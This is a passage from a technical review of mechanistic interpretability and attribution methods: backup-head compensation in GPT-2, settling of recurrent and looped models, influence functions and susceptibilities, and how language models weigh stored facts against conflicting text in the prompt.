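5. Subtract the size of the change in step 2 from the size of the change in step 4, and rank the heads by the result.

If v_i is the change in the logit of token i and p_i is that token's probability in the intact model, the size of a change is

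Σ_i p_i (v_i − v̄)²

where v̄ is the average change weighted by the same probabilities. This covers the whole vocabulary, so the method doesn't need to know the right answer. In GPT-2 small, with 141 candidate heads, it takes 284 runs per prompt.

The pre-emption example from the section on redundancy, y = a + b(1 − a) with a = b = 1, shows why the second round of removals helps. Removing b changes nothing while a is present, but lowers y by 1 once a has been removed. Removing an irrelevant component changes nothing in either case.

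For the two-name task, *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports a score of 0.941 for recovering the eight known backups. The score is the probability that a known backup ranks above a head that isn't one, so 0.5 is chance. The best standard attribution method applied to the intact model scored 0.665, and measuring the heads only after the removal scored 0.758. Recovery also depended on removing the name movers specifically. Removing other sets of three heads, matched to the name movers in the damage they caused and their depth in the network, gave an average score of 0.40 across sixteen sets.

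The results at the top of the ranking are weaker than these figures. Only four of the eight known backups were among the first eight heads, and six were among the first twenty. The test is also partly circular, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by removing the name movers. The method scored 0.983 on a second reference set of five heads, which avoids this problem because they were chosen without removing anything.

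The backups could be detected in the intact model, though. A ranking of heads by how closely the size of their output followed that of the name movers across prompts scored 0.93 on the eight known backups. But when the researchers removed the top eight heads in that ranking together with the name movers, the effect on the output was less like that of removing the real backups than when they used the heads from conditional co-ablation.

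Another test checked whether the selected heads do the compensating. The researchers removed the name movers and kept the top eight heads from responding by holding them at their intact values. Holding these heads fixed lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the eight known backups and an average of 0.27 for random heads. The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. The ranking agreed with a direct measure of compensation in eleven of twelve tests covering four kinds of head, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

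### Where the two accounts conflict

The two papers disagree less about the data than their wording suggests. Suppose y = a + b(1 − a), with a = 1 in the intact model. There b has no effect, so it counts as dormant. But b's effect is 1 − a, which falls linearly as a rises, so b is also a counterweight. Lowering a from 1 to 0.9 already gives b an effect of 0.1. The accounts conflict only over components that stay inactive until the reduction in another component passes some threshold.

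*Conditional Co-Ablation* includes a test of this, in which the researchers scaled down the name movers' output in steps. The middle column gives the fall in the logit difference from removing one known backup, averaged over all eight:

| Share of the name movers' output removed | Effect of removing a backup | Straight line between the ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| 25% | 0.062 | 0.061 |
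| 50% | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| 75% | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 100% | 0.104 | 0.104 |

This supports Ahmad and colleagues. There is no sign of a threshold, and the backups have some effect before anything is removed.

Other measurements suggest that both forms of compensation from the first table occur in this circuit. Removing the three name movers eliminated their direct contribution of 2.52, but the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68, and that of the other 133 heads rose by about the same amount, from −0.77 to +0.39. Some of the change in the other heads is presumably weaker opposition, since they include the suppressing head. The backups already supported the right name before the removal, so a negative slope doesn't mean that a component opposes the answer.

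The papers disagree about one head, the sixth in layer 10. *Conditional Co-Ablation* presents it as a typical dormant backup, whose direct contribution rises from 0.07 to 0.21 when the name movers are removed. Ahmad and colleagues measured a slope of −0.012, with a standard error of 0.007, and classified its response as flat. They left one of those name movers in place, but it is in the same layer as this head and so can't affect the head's output.

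A likelier reason is that the interventions differ. The midpoint between two prompts keeps whatever the name movers write for both, while zero ablation removes that too. A head that responds to this shared part would appear not to respond on the dose scale but would respond to zero ablation. This can't happen with a neuron, whose value is a single number, so that every replacement falls on the scale, but an attention head writes a vector, and zero usually lies off the line between its two values. The result also depends on details of the measurement. With the reference that Ahmad and colleagues used for the factual task, all ten later heads followed the law.

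Measuring this head's response on individual prompts would decide between the accounts. The investigator would move the same name movers in small steps, once towards zero and once towards their values on the partner prompt, and record the head's contribution at each step. A contribution that changes proportionally from the first step would support a standing coefficient, while one that stays flat and then jumps would show a switch. Averages over prompts can't distinguish the two, because if the head switched on at 10% removal for some prompts and at 50% or 90% for others, with the thresholds evenly spread, the average would still be a straight line. If the contribution changes proportionally as the name movers move towards zero but stays flat as they move towards the partner's values, the coefficient exists but a single dose scale can't describe it.

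### Rankings that fail after an intervention

A ranking of components describes the model it was measured in. Suppose a model has the two heads from the opening example, A and B, and a third head, C, that adds 0.5 to the output and has no substitute. With all three heads intact, the output is 1.5.

| Head | Direct response, intact model | Total response, intact model | Total response after A is gone |
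|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.3 | – |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose someone wants to weaken this behaviour by deleting two heads. Both rankings from the intact model put A and C in the top two, in different orders, but deleting them leaves an output of 0.7 from B. Deleting A and B would leave only 0.5. Both rankings are correct for the intact model, but the first deletion changes what the other heads do.

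GPT-2 small shows the same change on a larger scale. With the name movers present, removing all eight known backups lowers the logit difference by 0.30. With the name movers already removed, removing the backups lowers it by a further 1.02. McGrath and colleagues warn that automated searches that rank components by total response are vulnerable to this problem. Remeasuring the remaining components after each removal reduces the problem but requires many more runs, and it can still miss a pair of perfect substitutes.

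Compensation is less of a problem when an investigator only needs to know which components belong to a circuit. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so an important component may still stand out after compensation reduces its measured effect by 70%. The components most likely to be misclassified are those near the cutoff and those whose loss the rest of the model fully compensates for.

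## The steady-state assumption

The static equations of modular response analysis require both the undisturbed and the perturbed network to have settled, as Borg and colleagues state. Since some influences act faster than others, an early reading can put them in the wrong order. What it means to settle depends on the system:

| System | What changes over time | When the response is complete |
|---|---|---|
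| Living cell | Amounts and activities of proteins | When they stop changing |
| One forward pass of a transformer | Nothing | Once the investigator recomputes every later layer |
| Recurrent network | The internal state | When further steps leave the state unchanged |
| Text generation | The text written so far | When the text ends |
| Training | The model's parameters | When further training leaves them unchanged |

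A single forward pass has no feedback, so its total response to a perturbation, including any compensation by later layers, does not change afterward. The response can change over time when a system's outputs feed back into it, as happens at each step of a recurrent network, each token of generated text and each training update.

### Feedback and the settled response

A recurrent network applies one function F again and again to its own state z, together with an outside influence u:

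z_{t+1} = F(z_t, u)

Suppose the state has settled. The investigator changes u slightly, keeps it at the new value and follows the deviation Δz from the old state. To first order,

Δz_{t+1} = J Δz_t + b

Here b is the direct push, the change that the new value of u causes in one step, and the table J holds the slopes of F with respect to the state. The deviation starts at zero, so after T steps it is

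Δz_T = (I + J + J² + … + J^(T−1)) b

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged. Each power of J stands for one more trip around the feedback loop. Once the deviation stops changing, Δz = J Δz + b, and solving for Δz gives the settled response:

Δz = (I − J)⁻¹ b

The deviation settles for every possible push only if the *spectral radius* of J, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below one. The gap remaining after T steps is then J^T times the settled response, and this gap eventually shrinks geometrically. When the condition fails, the formula can still return a finite but wrong answer. For a single unit that feeds back 1.1 times its own value, it returns 1/(1 − 1.1) = −10 for a push of 1, while the actual deviation is positive and grows without limit.

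Suppose influence A acts on the output through a unit with feedback 0.9 and output weight 1, and influence B acts through a unit with feedback 0.2 and output weight 3. Both units receive a sustained perturbation of 1.

| Steps | Response to A | Response to B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 3.60 |
| 4 | 3.44 | 3.74 |
| 5 | 4.10 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 6.51 | 3.75 |
| Settled | 10.00 | 3.75 |

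After one step, B's effect is three times as large as A's. A overtakes B at step five, and its final effect is more than two and a half times B's. B reaches 80% of its final effect after one step, while A takes 22 steps to reach 90%.

The settled ranking can be wrong if the network stops before it settles. If the network produces its output after four steps, B has the larger effect on that output because A's response hasn't finished growing. An investigator who can rerun the network should therefore measure the response at the step where the network stops. The settled formula is appropriate when the network runs until it settles, or long enough that any remaining change is negligible.

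The result also depends on how long the push lasts. If the investigator pushes for only one step, the response to A goes 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, and the response to B goes 3, 0.6, 0.12. Both fade to zero, so their final values don't measure how strongly a lasting change in either influence would affect the output.

### Looped language models

Some recent language models, called *looped* or depth-recurrent models, pass their state through the same block of layers several times before predicting the next token. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) describes a design that starts the state as random noise and feeds the encoded input into every loop. This encourages the state to settle at a *fixed point*, a state that another loop leaves unchanged, and makes that point depend on the input instead of on the number of loops.

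Not every looped model reaches a steady state. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four looped models for 128 loops on 256 school mathematics problems. The states of Huginn, Parcae and a looped version of Llama quickly approached fixed points, while Ouro's kept drifting. In the models that settled, each layer in the loop reached its own fixed point, so the state repeated the same cycle on every loop, and the attention patterns stopped changing.

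Blayney and colleagues connect this to the spectral radius. They write the update as a linear part plus what the attention and MLP layers add, and calculate the radius of the linear part alone. That radius is exactly 1 without fresh input at each loop, and it was between 0.45 and 0.52 in three trained models with fresh input. Feedback of that size would only about double a response before it settled. But the full J includes the slopes of the attention and MLP layers, so a low radius for the linear part doesn't prove that the model settles. The calculation also doesn't apply to Huginn or Ouro, which normalize the state. The runs of 128 loops are better evidence about whether a model settles.

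Even a run can mislead if the investigator picks the wrong measure. In one randomly initialized design, the state grew without bound, but each loop's addition became small relative to the state, so its direction hardly changed and it appeared to converge. Slow feedback causes a similar problem. In the worked case, the 19th step changes the response to A by less than 2%, although the response after 18 steps is still 15% short of its final value.

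A single loop count may not suit every token either. *Towards Looped Models Done Right* (Huang, Shi et al., 2026) counted a token in Huginn as settled once its state changed by less than 2% per loop for the rest of the run. Tokens in the same text settled after different numbers of loops, and a later token could settle before an earlier one. A token's position in the text only weakly predicted how many loops it took to settle (rank correlation 0.14).

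Huang and colleagues also describe a test that doesn't rely on the size of the changes. While a model processes a token, it normally reads information about earlier tokens from the same loop. If the states have settled, giving it the information from the final loop instead should make little difference. This substitution barely changed Huginn's accuracy on mathematics problems, but Ouro's collapsed. Training also affects how well a model tolerates extra loops. Huang and colleagues trained models with five loops and then ran them for 64. Perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose by over 25% when training had calculated gradients through all five loops, but by at most 2% when it had used only the last two.

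If a looped model settles to a single fixed point for a given input, replacing its state once in an early loop has almost no effect on the output, however important the replaced components are. The later loops return the state to the same fixed point. Changing the same component in every loop, however, can move the fixed point. Studies of looped models therefore need to report which component they perturbed and in which loops.

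### Measuring the time course

When a system hasn't settled, an investigator can measure how fast it is changing and use that in the equations. The equation for module i then becomes

Δ(dx_i/dt) = Σ_j F_ij Δx_j

where F_ij = ∂f_i/∂x_j is the slope of module i's rate with respect to module j, and Δ is the difference between the perturbed and unperturbed network at the same moment. The perturbation must again not act directly on module i. A nonzero left side fixes the scale of the slopes, which steady-state data leave open, so the investigator can also recover how strongly a module regulates itself.

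In the worked case, two early readings of each response are enough to predict the final ranking. The response to A is 1.0 after one step and 1.9 after two. The second step added 0.9 times as much as the first, so the feedback is 0.9 and the settled response is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. For B, the first step added 3 and the second added 0.6, so the feedback is 0.2 and the settled response is 3/0.8 = 3.75. The calculation correctly ranks A first, even though B is ahead in both readings. But if A's second reading were 1.95 instead of 1.9, an error of less than 3%, the estimated feedback would be 0.95 and the predicted settled response would double to 20.

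Sarmah, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Network Inference from Perturbation Time Course Data*, found the same sensitivity in simulated biological networks. For a network of n modules, their method needs n + 1 time courses after a stimulus: one without any perturbation, and one with each module perturbed in turn. At each time point, the unperturbed course gives n equations. Each perturbed course gives n − 1, because they discard the equation for the perturbed module so that they don't have to know how the perturbation acts on it. That makes n + n(n − 1) = n² equations for n² unknown slopes.

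The first test used two modules, one of which activates the other, with 11 readings per time course. Solving the equations directly gave good estimates when there was no noise, but with noise one tenth as large as the signal, the estimates varied by more than ten times the true values and their signs were unreliable.

Instead of solving the equations directly, Sarmah and colleagues then guessed a set of strengths, calculated the whole time course it would produce, and adjusted the guess to reduce the squared differences from the data. This method recovered the network accurately from the same noisy data. It avoids estimating rates of change from neighbouring readings, a step that magnifies noise. An earlier time-course method by Sontag and colleagues needed several distinct perturbations of the same module and second derivatives, which are even more sensitive to noise.

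In tests on random networks of two and three modules, 7 to 11 evenly spaced readings usually gave reasonable results. In models of gene regulation, partly suppressing a gene was often more informative than removing it, as Mekedem and colleagues suspected from their data on human cells. Signalling networks were harder, and Sarmah and colleagues conclude that the method can reconstruct them only under quite restricted conditions. This limitation is serious because biologists often apply network reconstruction to signalling.

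Noise is rarely a problem in an artificial recurrent network. The investigator can record the network's state at every step, run it for as long as it would normally run, and check whether the ranking of the influences has stopped changing.

### Perturbations in generated text

When a model's outputs become its next inputs, as in text generation, earlier inputs affect later ones. Chattopadhyay and colleagues point out that this violates their attribution method's assumption that inputs do not cause one another.

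Suppose a prompt contains a document that gives Tokyo as the capital of France, and an instruction to rely on the document. The model opens its answer with either "According to the document" or "The capital". It names Tokyo in 95% of answers with the first opening and 30% of answers with the second. With the instruction, it chooses the first opening 80% of the time, so it names Tokyo in 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 30% = 82% of answers. Removing the instruction reduces the use of the first opening to 20% without changing how often the model names Tokyo after each opening. Rewording the document doesn't affect the choice of opening but makes Tokyo 10 percentage points less likely after each.

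| What the investigator measures | Effect of removing the instruction | Effect of rewording the document |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the opening "According to the document" | −60 points | 0 |
| Chance of "Tokyo", with the opening held fixed | 0 | −10 points |
| Chance of "Tokyo" in freely written answers | −39 points | −10 points |

An investigator who measures only the token "Tokyo" in a finished answer will conclude that the document's wording drove it. The instruction has almost four times as large an effect on the answers the model would write, but all of that effect passes through the opening. Holding the written words fixed gives the direct response, while letting the model write freely gives the total response. The difference is the part of the effect that passes through the written text.

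Measuring the total response takes many runs, because the model picks its words partly at random. With 100 answers under each condition, the standard error of the difference in this example is about 6 points. That is small enough to detect the instruction's effect but too large to measure the wording's effect reliably. Using the same random numbers with and without the perturbation can reduce this noise, at least until the two texts diverge.

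Turning randomness off creates a different problem. If the model always writes its most probable token, a perturbation changes the output only when it changes which token is most probable. In the example, rewording the document would then change no answers, and removing the instruction would change every answer, assuming "Paris" is the only alternative. Neither result shows how much the probabilities changed.

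An early influence can persist through a transformer's internal values as well as through written words. The transformer keeps these values from earlier positions and uses them at later ones, which is why deleting the document after the answer had no effect in the tests by Afendulev and colleagues. To remove an influence from the middle of a conversation, an investigator therefore has to delete the words and recompute the later internal values.

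In *Order Is Not Control*, Seneque, Ho and colleagues (2026) measured responses on whole completions and tried to predict from the intervention whether each measured property would rise, fall or stay the same. About 73% of the predictions were right, and about 84% were right for the properties that did change. The final effect of an intervention is thus partly predictable, but these measurements don't track changes from token to token, so they don't show where in the text the outcome becomes fixed.

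### Influence functions

Researchers can also study how perturbing the training data would change the trained model. Computing the exact change requires retraining the model, which takes too much computation to do for every example, so *influence functions* estimate the change from a single trained model.

The estimate is a settled response of the same form as before. Gradient descent repeatedly changes the parameters w by −η∇L, where L is the total training loss and η the learning rate. At a minimum the gradient is zero. Now give training example i a little extra weight ε. Its own loss ℓ_i adds a push of −ηε∇ℓ_i at every step. The feedback table is J = I − ηH, where H is the Hessian of the loss, so the parameters settle at a distance of

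Δw = (ηH)⁻¹(−ηε∇ℓ_i) = −εH⁻¹∇ℓ_i

from the old minimum. The learning rate cancels because it affects how fast the parameters move but not where they end up. For any quantity Q that depends on the parameters, such as the loss on a test question, the influence of example i is therefore

−∇Qᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_i

*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is unreliable for neural networks. The formula requires a single stable minimum where H is invertible. Neural networks have connected sets of equally good solutions, and the loss is flat along the directions that join them. Researchers also often want to measure influence during training, before the parameters reach a minimum.

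A flat direction has a feedback of exactly 1, so a push along it never settles. A nearly flat direction settles too slowly for its steady state to matter. With a curvature of 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.1, the feedback is 0.9999, and the parameters need about 10,000 steps to cover 63% of the distance to the steady state. Researchers usually handle this by adding a *damping* constant to the curvature. A damping of 0.01 reduces the estimated response in this direction from 1,000 to about 91 per unit of push, so the estimate depends mostly on the constant the researcher chose.

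### Susceptibilities

Another approach replaces the single minimum with a cloud of parameter settings. In Bayesian statistics, the *posterior* is a distribution over parameters that favours those that fit the data well. Here it is proportional to a prior multiplied by exp(−nβL(w)), where L(w) is now the average loss per example, n is the number of examples, and β controls how strongly the cloud concentrates on low losses. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, ask how an average over this cloud changes when the data change. Let a fraction h of the training data come from a different source, such as computer code, and let ⟨Q⟩ be the average of a quantity Q over the cloud. The susceptibility of Q is

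χ = (1/nβ) × ∂⟨Q⟩/∂h, at h = 0

Write ΔL(w) for the loss on the new source minus the loss on the old data. Mixing in the new source changes the loss by hΔL, which multiplies the weight of each parameter setting by exp(−nβhΔL), or about 1 − nβhΔL for small h. Settings that do badly on the new source lose weight, and the others gain it. If those settings also have high values of Q, the average of Q falls. Working this out to first order gives

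χ = −(⟨QΔL⟩ − ⟨Q⟩⟨ΔL⟩) = −Cov(Q, ΔL)

The response to new data therefore equals the negative of a covariance in the original cloud, so calculating it requires no training on the new data. For example, take two equally likely settings with Q = 1 and Q = 3, and let ΔL be 0 for the first and 0.4 for the second. The covariance is 0.6 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.2, so χ is −0.2. If nβh is 0.1, the second setting keeps 96% of its weight and the average of Q falls from 2 to 1.98, as the formula predicts.

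To study one component of a network, Baker and colleagues let Q be the rise in loss when only that component's parameters vary. They can't sample the full posterior of a neural network, so they add a penalty for moving away from the trained parameters. They draw samples with *stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics*, which adds random noise to gradient steps, and calculate the covariance from them.

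This removes the need to invert H, and Lee and colleagues use a version for single training examples at any stage of training. The calculation still assumes a steady state, but that state is now a settled distribution instead of a single point, and the equality with a covariance holds only for that distribution. Successive samples resemble one another, so the sampler may not have explored the distribution fully. Baker and colleagues say that the effect of the sampler's settings on the estimates is poorly understood. Each component also needs its own set of samples.

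They applied the method to a transformer with 3 million parameters, two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP layers. For each of thousands of tokens in context, they estimated how each head responds when that token becomes more frequent in that context. They then used principal component analysis to find the patterns that account for most of the variation in these estimates. The leading pattern, which all heads shared, accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. It roughly separated the starts of words from their ends.

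The next pattern covered only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it divided the heads exactly as earlier research had. The heads of the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences, had one sign and the other heads had the opposite sign. Eight heads can be split into two groups in 127 ways, so an exact match in each layer is unlikely to be chance. The pattern also held in all four training runs. The match with heads already known to handle brackets was looser. These results appeared at ICLR in 2026.

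But susceptibilities are a poor substitute for the perturbations discussed so far. Baker and colleagues found almost no correlation between a head's susceptibility for a token and the change in that token's loss from ablating the head. The method can group components that respond alike to the training data, but it doesn't rank them by their effect on a particular output.

Retraining can test whether the predicted responses occur. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, did this with a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which is a model that scores answers. It had learned to prefer long, heavily formatted ones. They estimated how each pair of answers in the training data affects the losses on a benchmark. Then they reweighted the pairs to improve the model on comparisons where the worse answer looks more impressive, accepting that it would get worse on those where the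 better answer looks more impressive. After retraining, accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points on the first kind of comparison and fell by 14.0 on the second, averaged over five runs.

Both changes went in the intended direction, which supports the predictions but doesn't test their exact size. The same weights also worked on Gemma models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, and partly worked on a Llama model. This suggests these responses reflect the data at least as much as the particular network.

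### Influence that changes during training

A training example's influence at the end of training can differ from its influence earlier. Lee and colleagues show this in a small network that learns the properties of animals and plants. The network first learns to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats. Training on a dog example initially helps the network learn about sparrows, because both are animals. While the network is learning to separate mammals from birds, training on the same example makes its predictions about sparrows worse.

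Their covariance estimate, an analytical solution and retraining without the dog example all gave a similar pattern over time. In another test, they removed an example only during short periods of training, and this did the most damage when its estimated influence was highest. These results are good evidence that the changes in influence are real, at least in a network simple enough to analyse. They also report sudden changes in influence in language models, at stages of training that earlier research had identified.

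A peak can occur because, during a transition, the cloud of parameters splits between two kinds of solution. If a fraction π of the cloud is in one group, and the losses of two examples differ by d₁ and d₂ between the groups, the split adds

π(1 − π) d₁ d₂

to their covariance. With both differences equal to 1, this is 0.25 when the groups are equal, 0.09 when one has 90% of the cloud, and zero before and after the transition.

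In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) found 510 groups of tokens to which the components of Pythia-14M, a small language model, respond in similar ways. Citing earlier measurements, they say that these responses, called susceptibilities, are small at the start of training and grow quickly as the model develops. A component with a small susceptibility to one kind of text early in training may therefore still become important for that text later.

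### Whether a training response is repeatable

Waiting for a training response to settle can make it harder to measure. In *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, Truong (2026) perturbed the optimizer instead of the data, using a one-layer transformer that was learning to add numbers modulo 97. The perturbation tripled weight decay, which steadily pulls the parameters towards zero, for 200 steps. From each of 114 saved checkpoints, Truong continued training three times with this perturbation at the start and three times with weight decay left unchanged. Each perturbed run was paired with an unperturbed run that used the same random numbers, so only the perturbation differed.

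The response was the difference in log test loss between the two runs in each pair. Truong then calculated how much of the variation in responses came from real differences between checkpoints and how much from the randomness of continued training.

| Steps after the checkpoint | Share of variation due to the checkpoint |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.934 |
| 1,000 | 0.594 |
| 2,000 | 0.531 |

The differences between checkpoints grew over time, but the random variation grew much faster. After 500 steps, the response is a repeatable property of the checkpoint, although there is no evidence that it is final. By 2,000 steps, nearly half of the variation is noise. More repeats of each continuation would reduce that noise but would require more training.

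Truong then tested whether checkpoints with similar internal states also respond similarly. Within a training run, fifteen measurements of the parameters, internal activity and optimizer improved predictions of the response over those based only on the size of the parameters and the losses. The measurements were less useful for matching checkpoints from different runs. Adding them reduced the mismatch in responses by 16.1%, but 30% of the control tests, which deliberately broke the link between the measurements and the responses, reduced it by at least as much.

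A weaker relationship may exist despite that negative result, because the test could reliably detect an artificial signal only when it was about 7.7 times as strong as the one in the real measurements. The study also covers only one task, one small architecture and one kind of perturbation. Truong treats similar responses as evidence that two checkpoints are in the same state with respect to the perturbation tested, not as proof that they would respond alike to other perturbations.

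Truong also notes that work on susceptibilities has no equivalent test of repeatability, because its estimates come from samples around one checkpoint rather than from continued training. The retraining in *Patterning in Practice* partly provides such a test. The gain of 14.2 points had a standard error of 1.2 across five runs, so the response to reweighting was repeatable even after a full course of training.

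## Stored knowledge, supplied text, images and instructions as competing sources

If a prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and a model answers "London", the answer must have come from the prompt, whereas "Warsaw" would most likely have come from training. Because the answers to such conflicting prompts reveal their source, investigators can concentrate on what determines which source the model uses.

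### A stored fact against a false statement

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, paired 248 countries with the capitals of other countries to make 62,992 false statements. They followed each statement with a question about the country's capital and recorded which city the model named. To find which parts of Pythia-1.4B were responsible, they scored each of its 384 attention heads by its direct contribution to the false city's logit minus the true city's. They then rescaled the most promising heads on a small set of examples and kept the ones that changed the most answers. Multiplying one head's values by −0.7 made the model name the false city in 88% of all prompts and the true city in 4%.

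A factor of 0 would have ablated the head, while a factor of −0.7 makes it lower the logit of the answer it normally supports. If the head normally adds 2.0 to the logit for "Warsaw", it now subtracts 1.4. The logit therefore falls by 3.4, compared with 2.0 under ablation. The experiment shows that this head can control the model's choice, but it exaggerates how much the head contributed to the original choice. Pushing the model towards the true city was harder.

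Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small favoured the false word (here, Google) over the true one (Apple) in 96% of 10,000 prompts. Two heads strongly favoured the true word by attending to the false word and lowering its logit, without raising the logit of the true word. These heads also worked against the right name in the two-name task of Wang and colleagues. Ablating both reduced the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. Multiplying their attention to the false word by five increased the share from 4% to 50%, and the same change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B increased it from 30% to 50%.

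This perturbation also takes the model outside its normal range. A head's attention weights normally add up to one, but multiplying a weight of 0.5 by five raises it to 2.5 and leaves the others unchanged. A replication, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025), confirmed that in both models the true answer wins because these heads suppress the false one.

The heads might suppress only false statements, or copying of any kind. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* by making the statement in the prompt true. If the heads suppressed only false statements, strengthening them should not have made the models less accurate. But with ten times the normal attention, both models gave the true answer less than 70% of the time, even though the prompt stated it. The heads suppress copying in general, so calling them "factual" is inaccurate.

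The extra true answers may not have come from stored knowledge either. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the right answer was part of the subject's name, as it would be in a question about who makes the Toyota Corolla. With ten times the normal attention, GPT-2 gave the true answer to 71% of these prompts but only 23% of the others. Overall, it gave the true answer to 53% of prompts, and more than four fifths of those answers were ones it could have copied from the subject. The most doubtful assumption is therefore that a true answer indicates recall. Pythia-6.9B's results depended less on prompts that contained the answer.

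Averages over a whole dataset can also hide a head's influence. Campregher and colleagues found two heads in Pythia-6.9B that favoured the true answer for some categories of question and the false one for others, though their average contributions were 0.00 and 0.03.

### Wording and missing knowledge

How often a model follows the prompt depends heavily on phrasing. In Campregher and colleagues' tests, GPT-2 small without any intervention gave the true answer to between 10 and 2,186 of 10,000 prompts, depending only on the structure of the prompt's two sentences.

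Fouilhé, Asher and Muller repeated the capitals experiment on 31 models in *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) and found that this also happens in newer ones. In Qwen3-14B, changing the question's wording shifted reliance on stored knowledge by 95 percentage points, though the paper's abstract gives a maximum of 80. In Pythia-2.8B, inserting a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of answers that followed the statement from 29% to 93%. In Ministral-3 models, the same paragraph lowered that share by up to 39 points. Larger models tended to rely more on stored knowledge, as Yu and colleagues had found, but training after the initial phase had opposite effects in different model families.

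A conflict also requires the model to have stored the fact. Fouilhé and colleagues checked this by asking each question without the false statement. The GPT-2 models and the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters recalled none of the book authors in the test, so when they repeated the author named in the prompt, no recalled answer competed with it. Any study of this kind needs the same check before interpreting an answer as a choice between two sources.

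### Exchanging values that occur naturally

Shih and colleagues avoided extreme scaling by swapping values that the model itself produces for authoritative claims, such as "The grass is definitely purple", with those it produces for doubtful ones, such as "There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple". They measured the share of prompts on which the model chose the claimed colour from a list of twelve.

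Shih and colleagues first looked for a direction that represents authority, using claims that were true. At each layer, they subtracted the average internal state under doubtful wording from the average under authoritative wording. They then ran pairs of prompts with false claims and exchanged only the component along this direction, at eight layers. Let p_H and p_L be the shares that follow the authoritative and the doubtful claim, and let an arrow mark the prompt that supplied the new values. The score is

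gap closure = [(p_L←H − p_L) + (p_H − p_H←L)] / (p_H − p_L)

The scores were 68% in Qwen2.5-7B, 56% in Llama-3.1-8B and 30% in OLMo-2-7B. The paper presents these as the share of the authority effect that the exchange reproduces, but its formula adds the results of two exchanges, so the score would be 200% if each exchange completely reversed the model's behaviour. On average, a single exchange moved the choice by 34%, 28% and 15% of the gap, so most of the effect of the wording doesn't pass through the exchanged values.

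The least certain assumption is that the direction is specific to authority. In Qwen the effect was about seven times that of the best matched control, but in Llama it was only 1.2 times as large as one kind of control, and in OLMo the difference was marginal. When Shih and colleagues also exchanged a second direction, the average effect on new facts in Qwen rose from 33% to 69% of the gap. But when they shuffled the authority labels before computing the directions, the effect was at least as large in all 99 trials. The second direction influenced the answer, but the larger effect was not evidence that it represented authority.

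The directions also carried over poorly to other questions. Directions learned from colour questions scored 9% on questions about what objects are made of, while directions learned from those material questions scored 57%.

### Several passages in one prompt

A model that answers from search results may have a dozen passages in its prompt. Identifying which of them the answer came from is called *context attribution*. ContextCite, a method from 2024, uses the regression described in the section on redundancy, but randomly removes passages instead of model components. It keeps the original answer fixed and measures the log-probability that the model assigns to it when some passages are missing. The regression produces a linear formula with one weight per passage.

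The fit adds a penalty proportional to the total size of the weights, which sets small ones to exactly zero. With independent, balanced removals, the penalty moves every weight towards zero by the same amount, stopping at zero. If that amount is 0.4, weights of 5, 0.3 and −0.2 become 4.6, 0 and 0. A formula with many zero weights is called *sparse*. When only a few passages matter, the fit can identify them from fewer runs than there are passages. The assumption most likely to fail is that the passages' effects add up, which is false if two passages both contain the answer.

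*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different quantity, the effect of removing each passage on its own from an otherwise complete prompt. Measuring this directly takes one run per passage. The paper instead removes each passage gradually, by raising a weight w_i from 0 (fully present) to 1 (removed), and expands the output metric in powers of these weights. The gradient gives the linear terms, and the higher-order terms correct this linear approximation.

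Each passage's own second-order term is hard to obtain because it is mixed with interactions between passages. Suppose that the second-order terms of two passages form this table:

| | Passage 1 | Passage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Passage 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Passage 2 | 3 | −1 |

Estimating the effect of removing one passage requires only that passage's diagonal entry in the table, 2 or −1. Differentiating the gradient along a chosen direction gives weighted sums of the rows without computing the table. With the signs (+1, +1), the row sums are 5 and 2. With (+1, −1), they are −1 and 4, and multiplying each by its passage's own sign gives −1 and −4. Averaging the two cases cancels the interaction and leaves 2 and −1. Each such calculation, called a *sketch*, gives an estimate for every passage at once. Liaw and colleagues use random complex numbers instead of signs, which extends the cancellation to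 third-order and higher terms. They also remove outright the passages whose estimates would be least certain.

To reach an error proportional to ε with 99% probability, the method needs a number of model calls proportional to

√log(1/ε) / ε

unless there are fewer passages than that. For ε = 0.01 this is about 215, times a constant. The number doesn't grow with the length of the prompt, though each call takes more computation than an ordinary run because it also calculates derivatives. Liaw and colleagues prove that no method using the same kind of calls can do better by more than a constant factor. An adaptation of earlier work would need a number of calls that grows with 1/ε² and with the logarithm of the number of passages.

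The guarantee depends on *stability*, which means that the higher-order terms shrink quickly. Attention can violate this. The method fades a passage by scaling down its attention weights and rescaling the rest. If a head gives a share c of its attention to the passage, then, with everything else fixed, the first N orders recover only

1 − c^N

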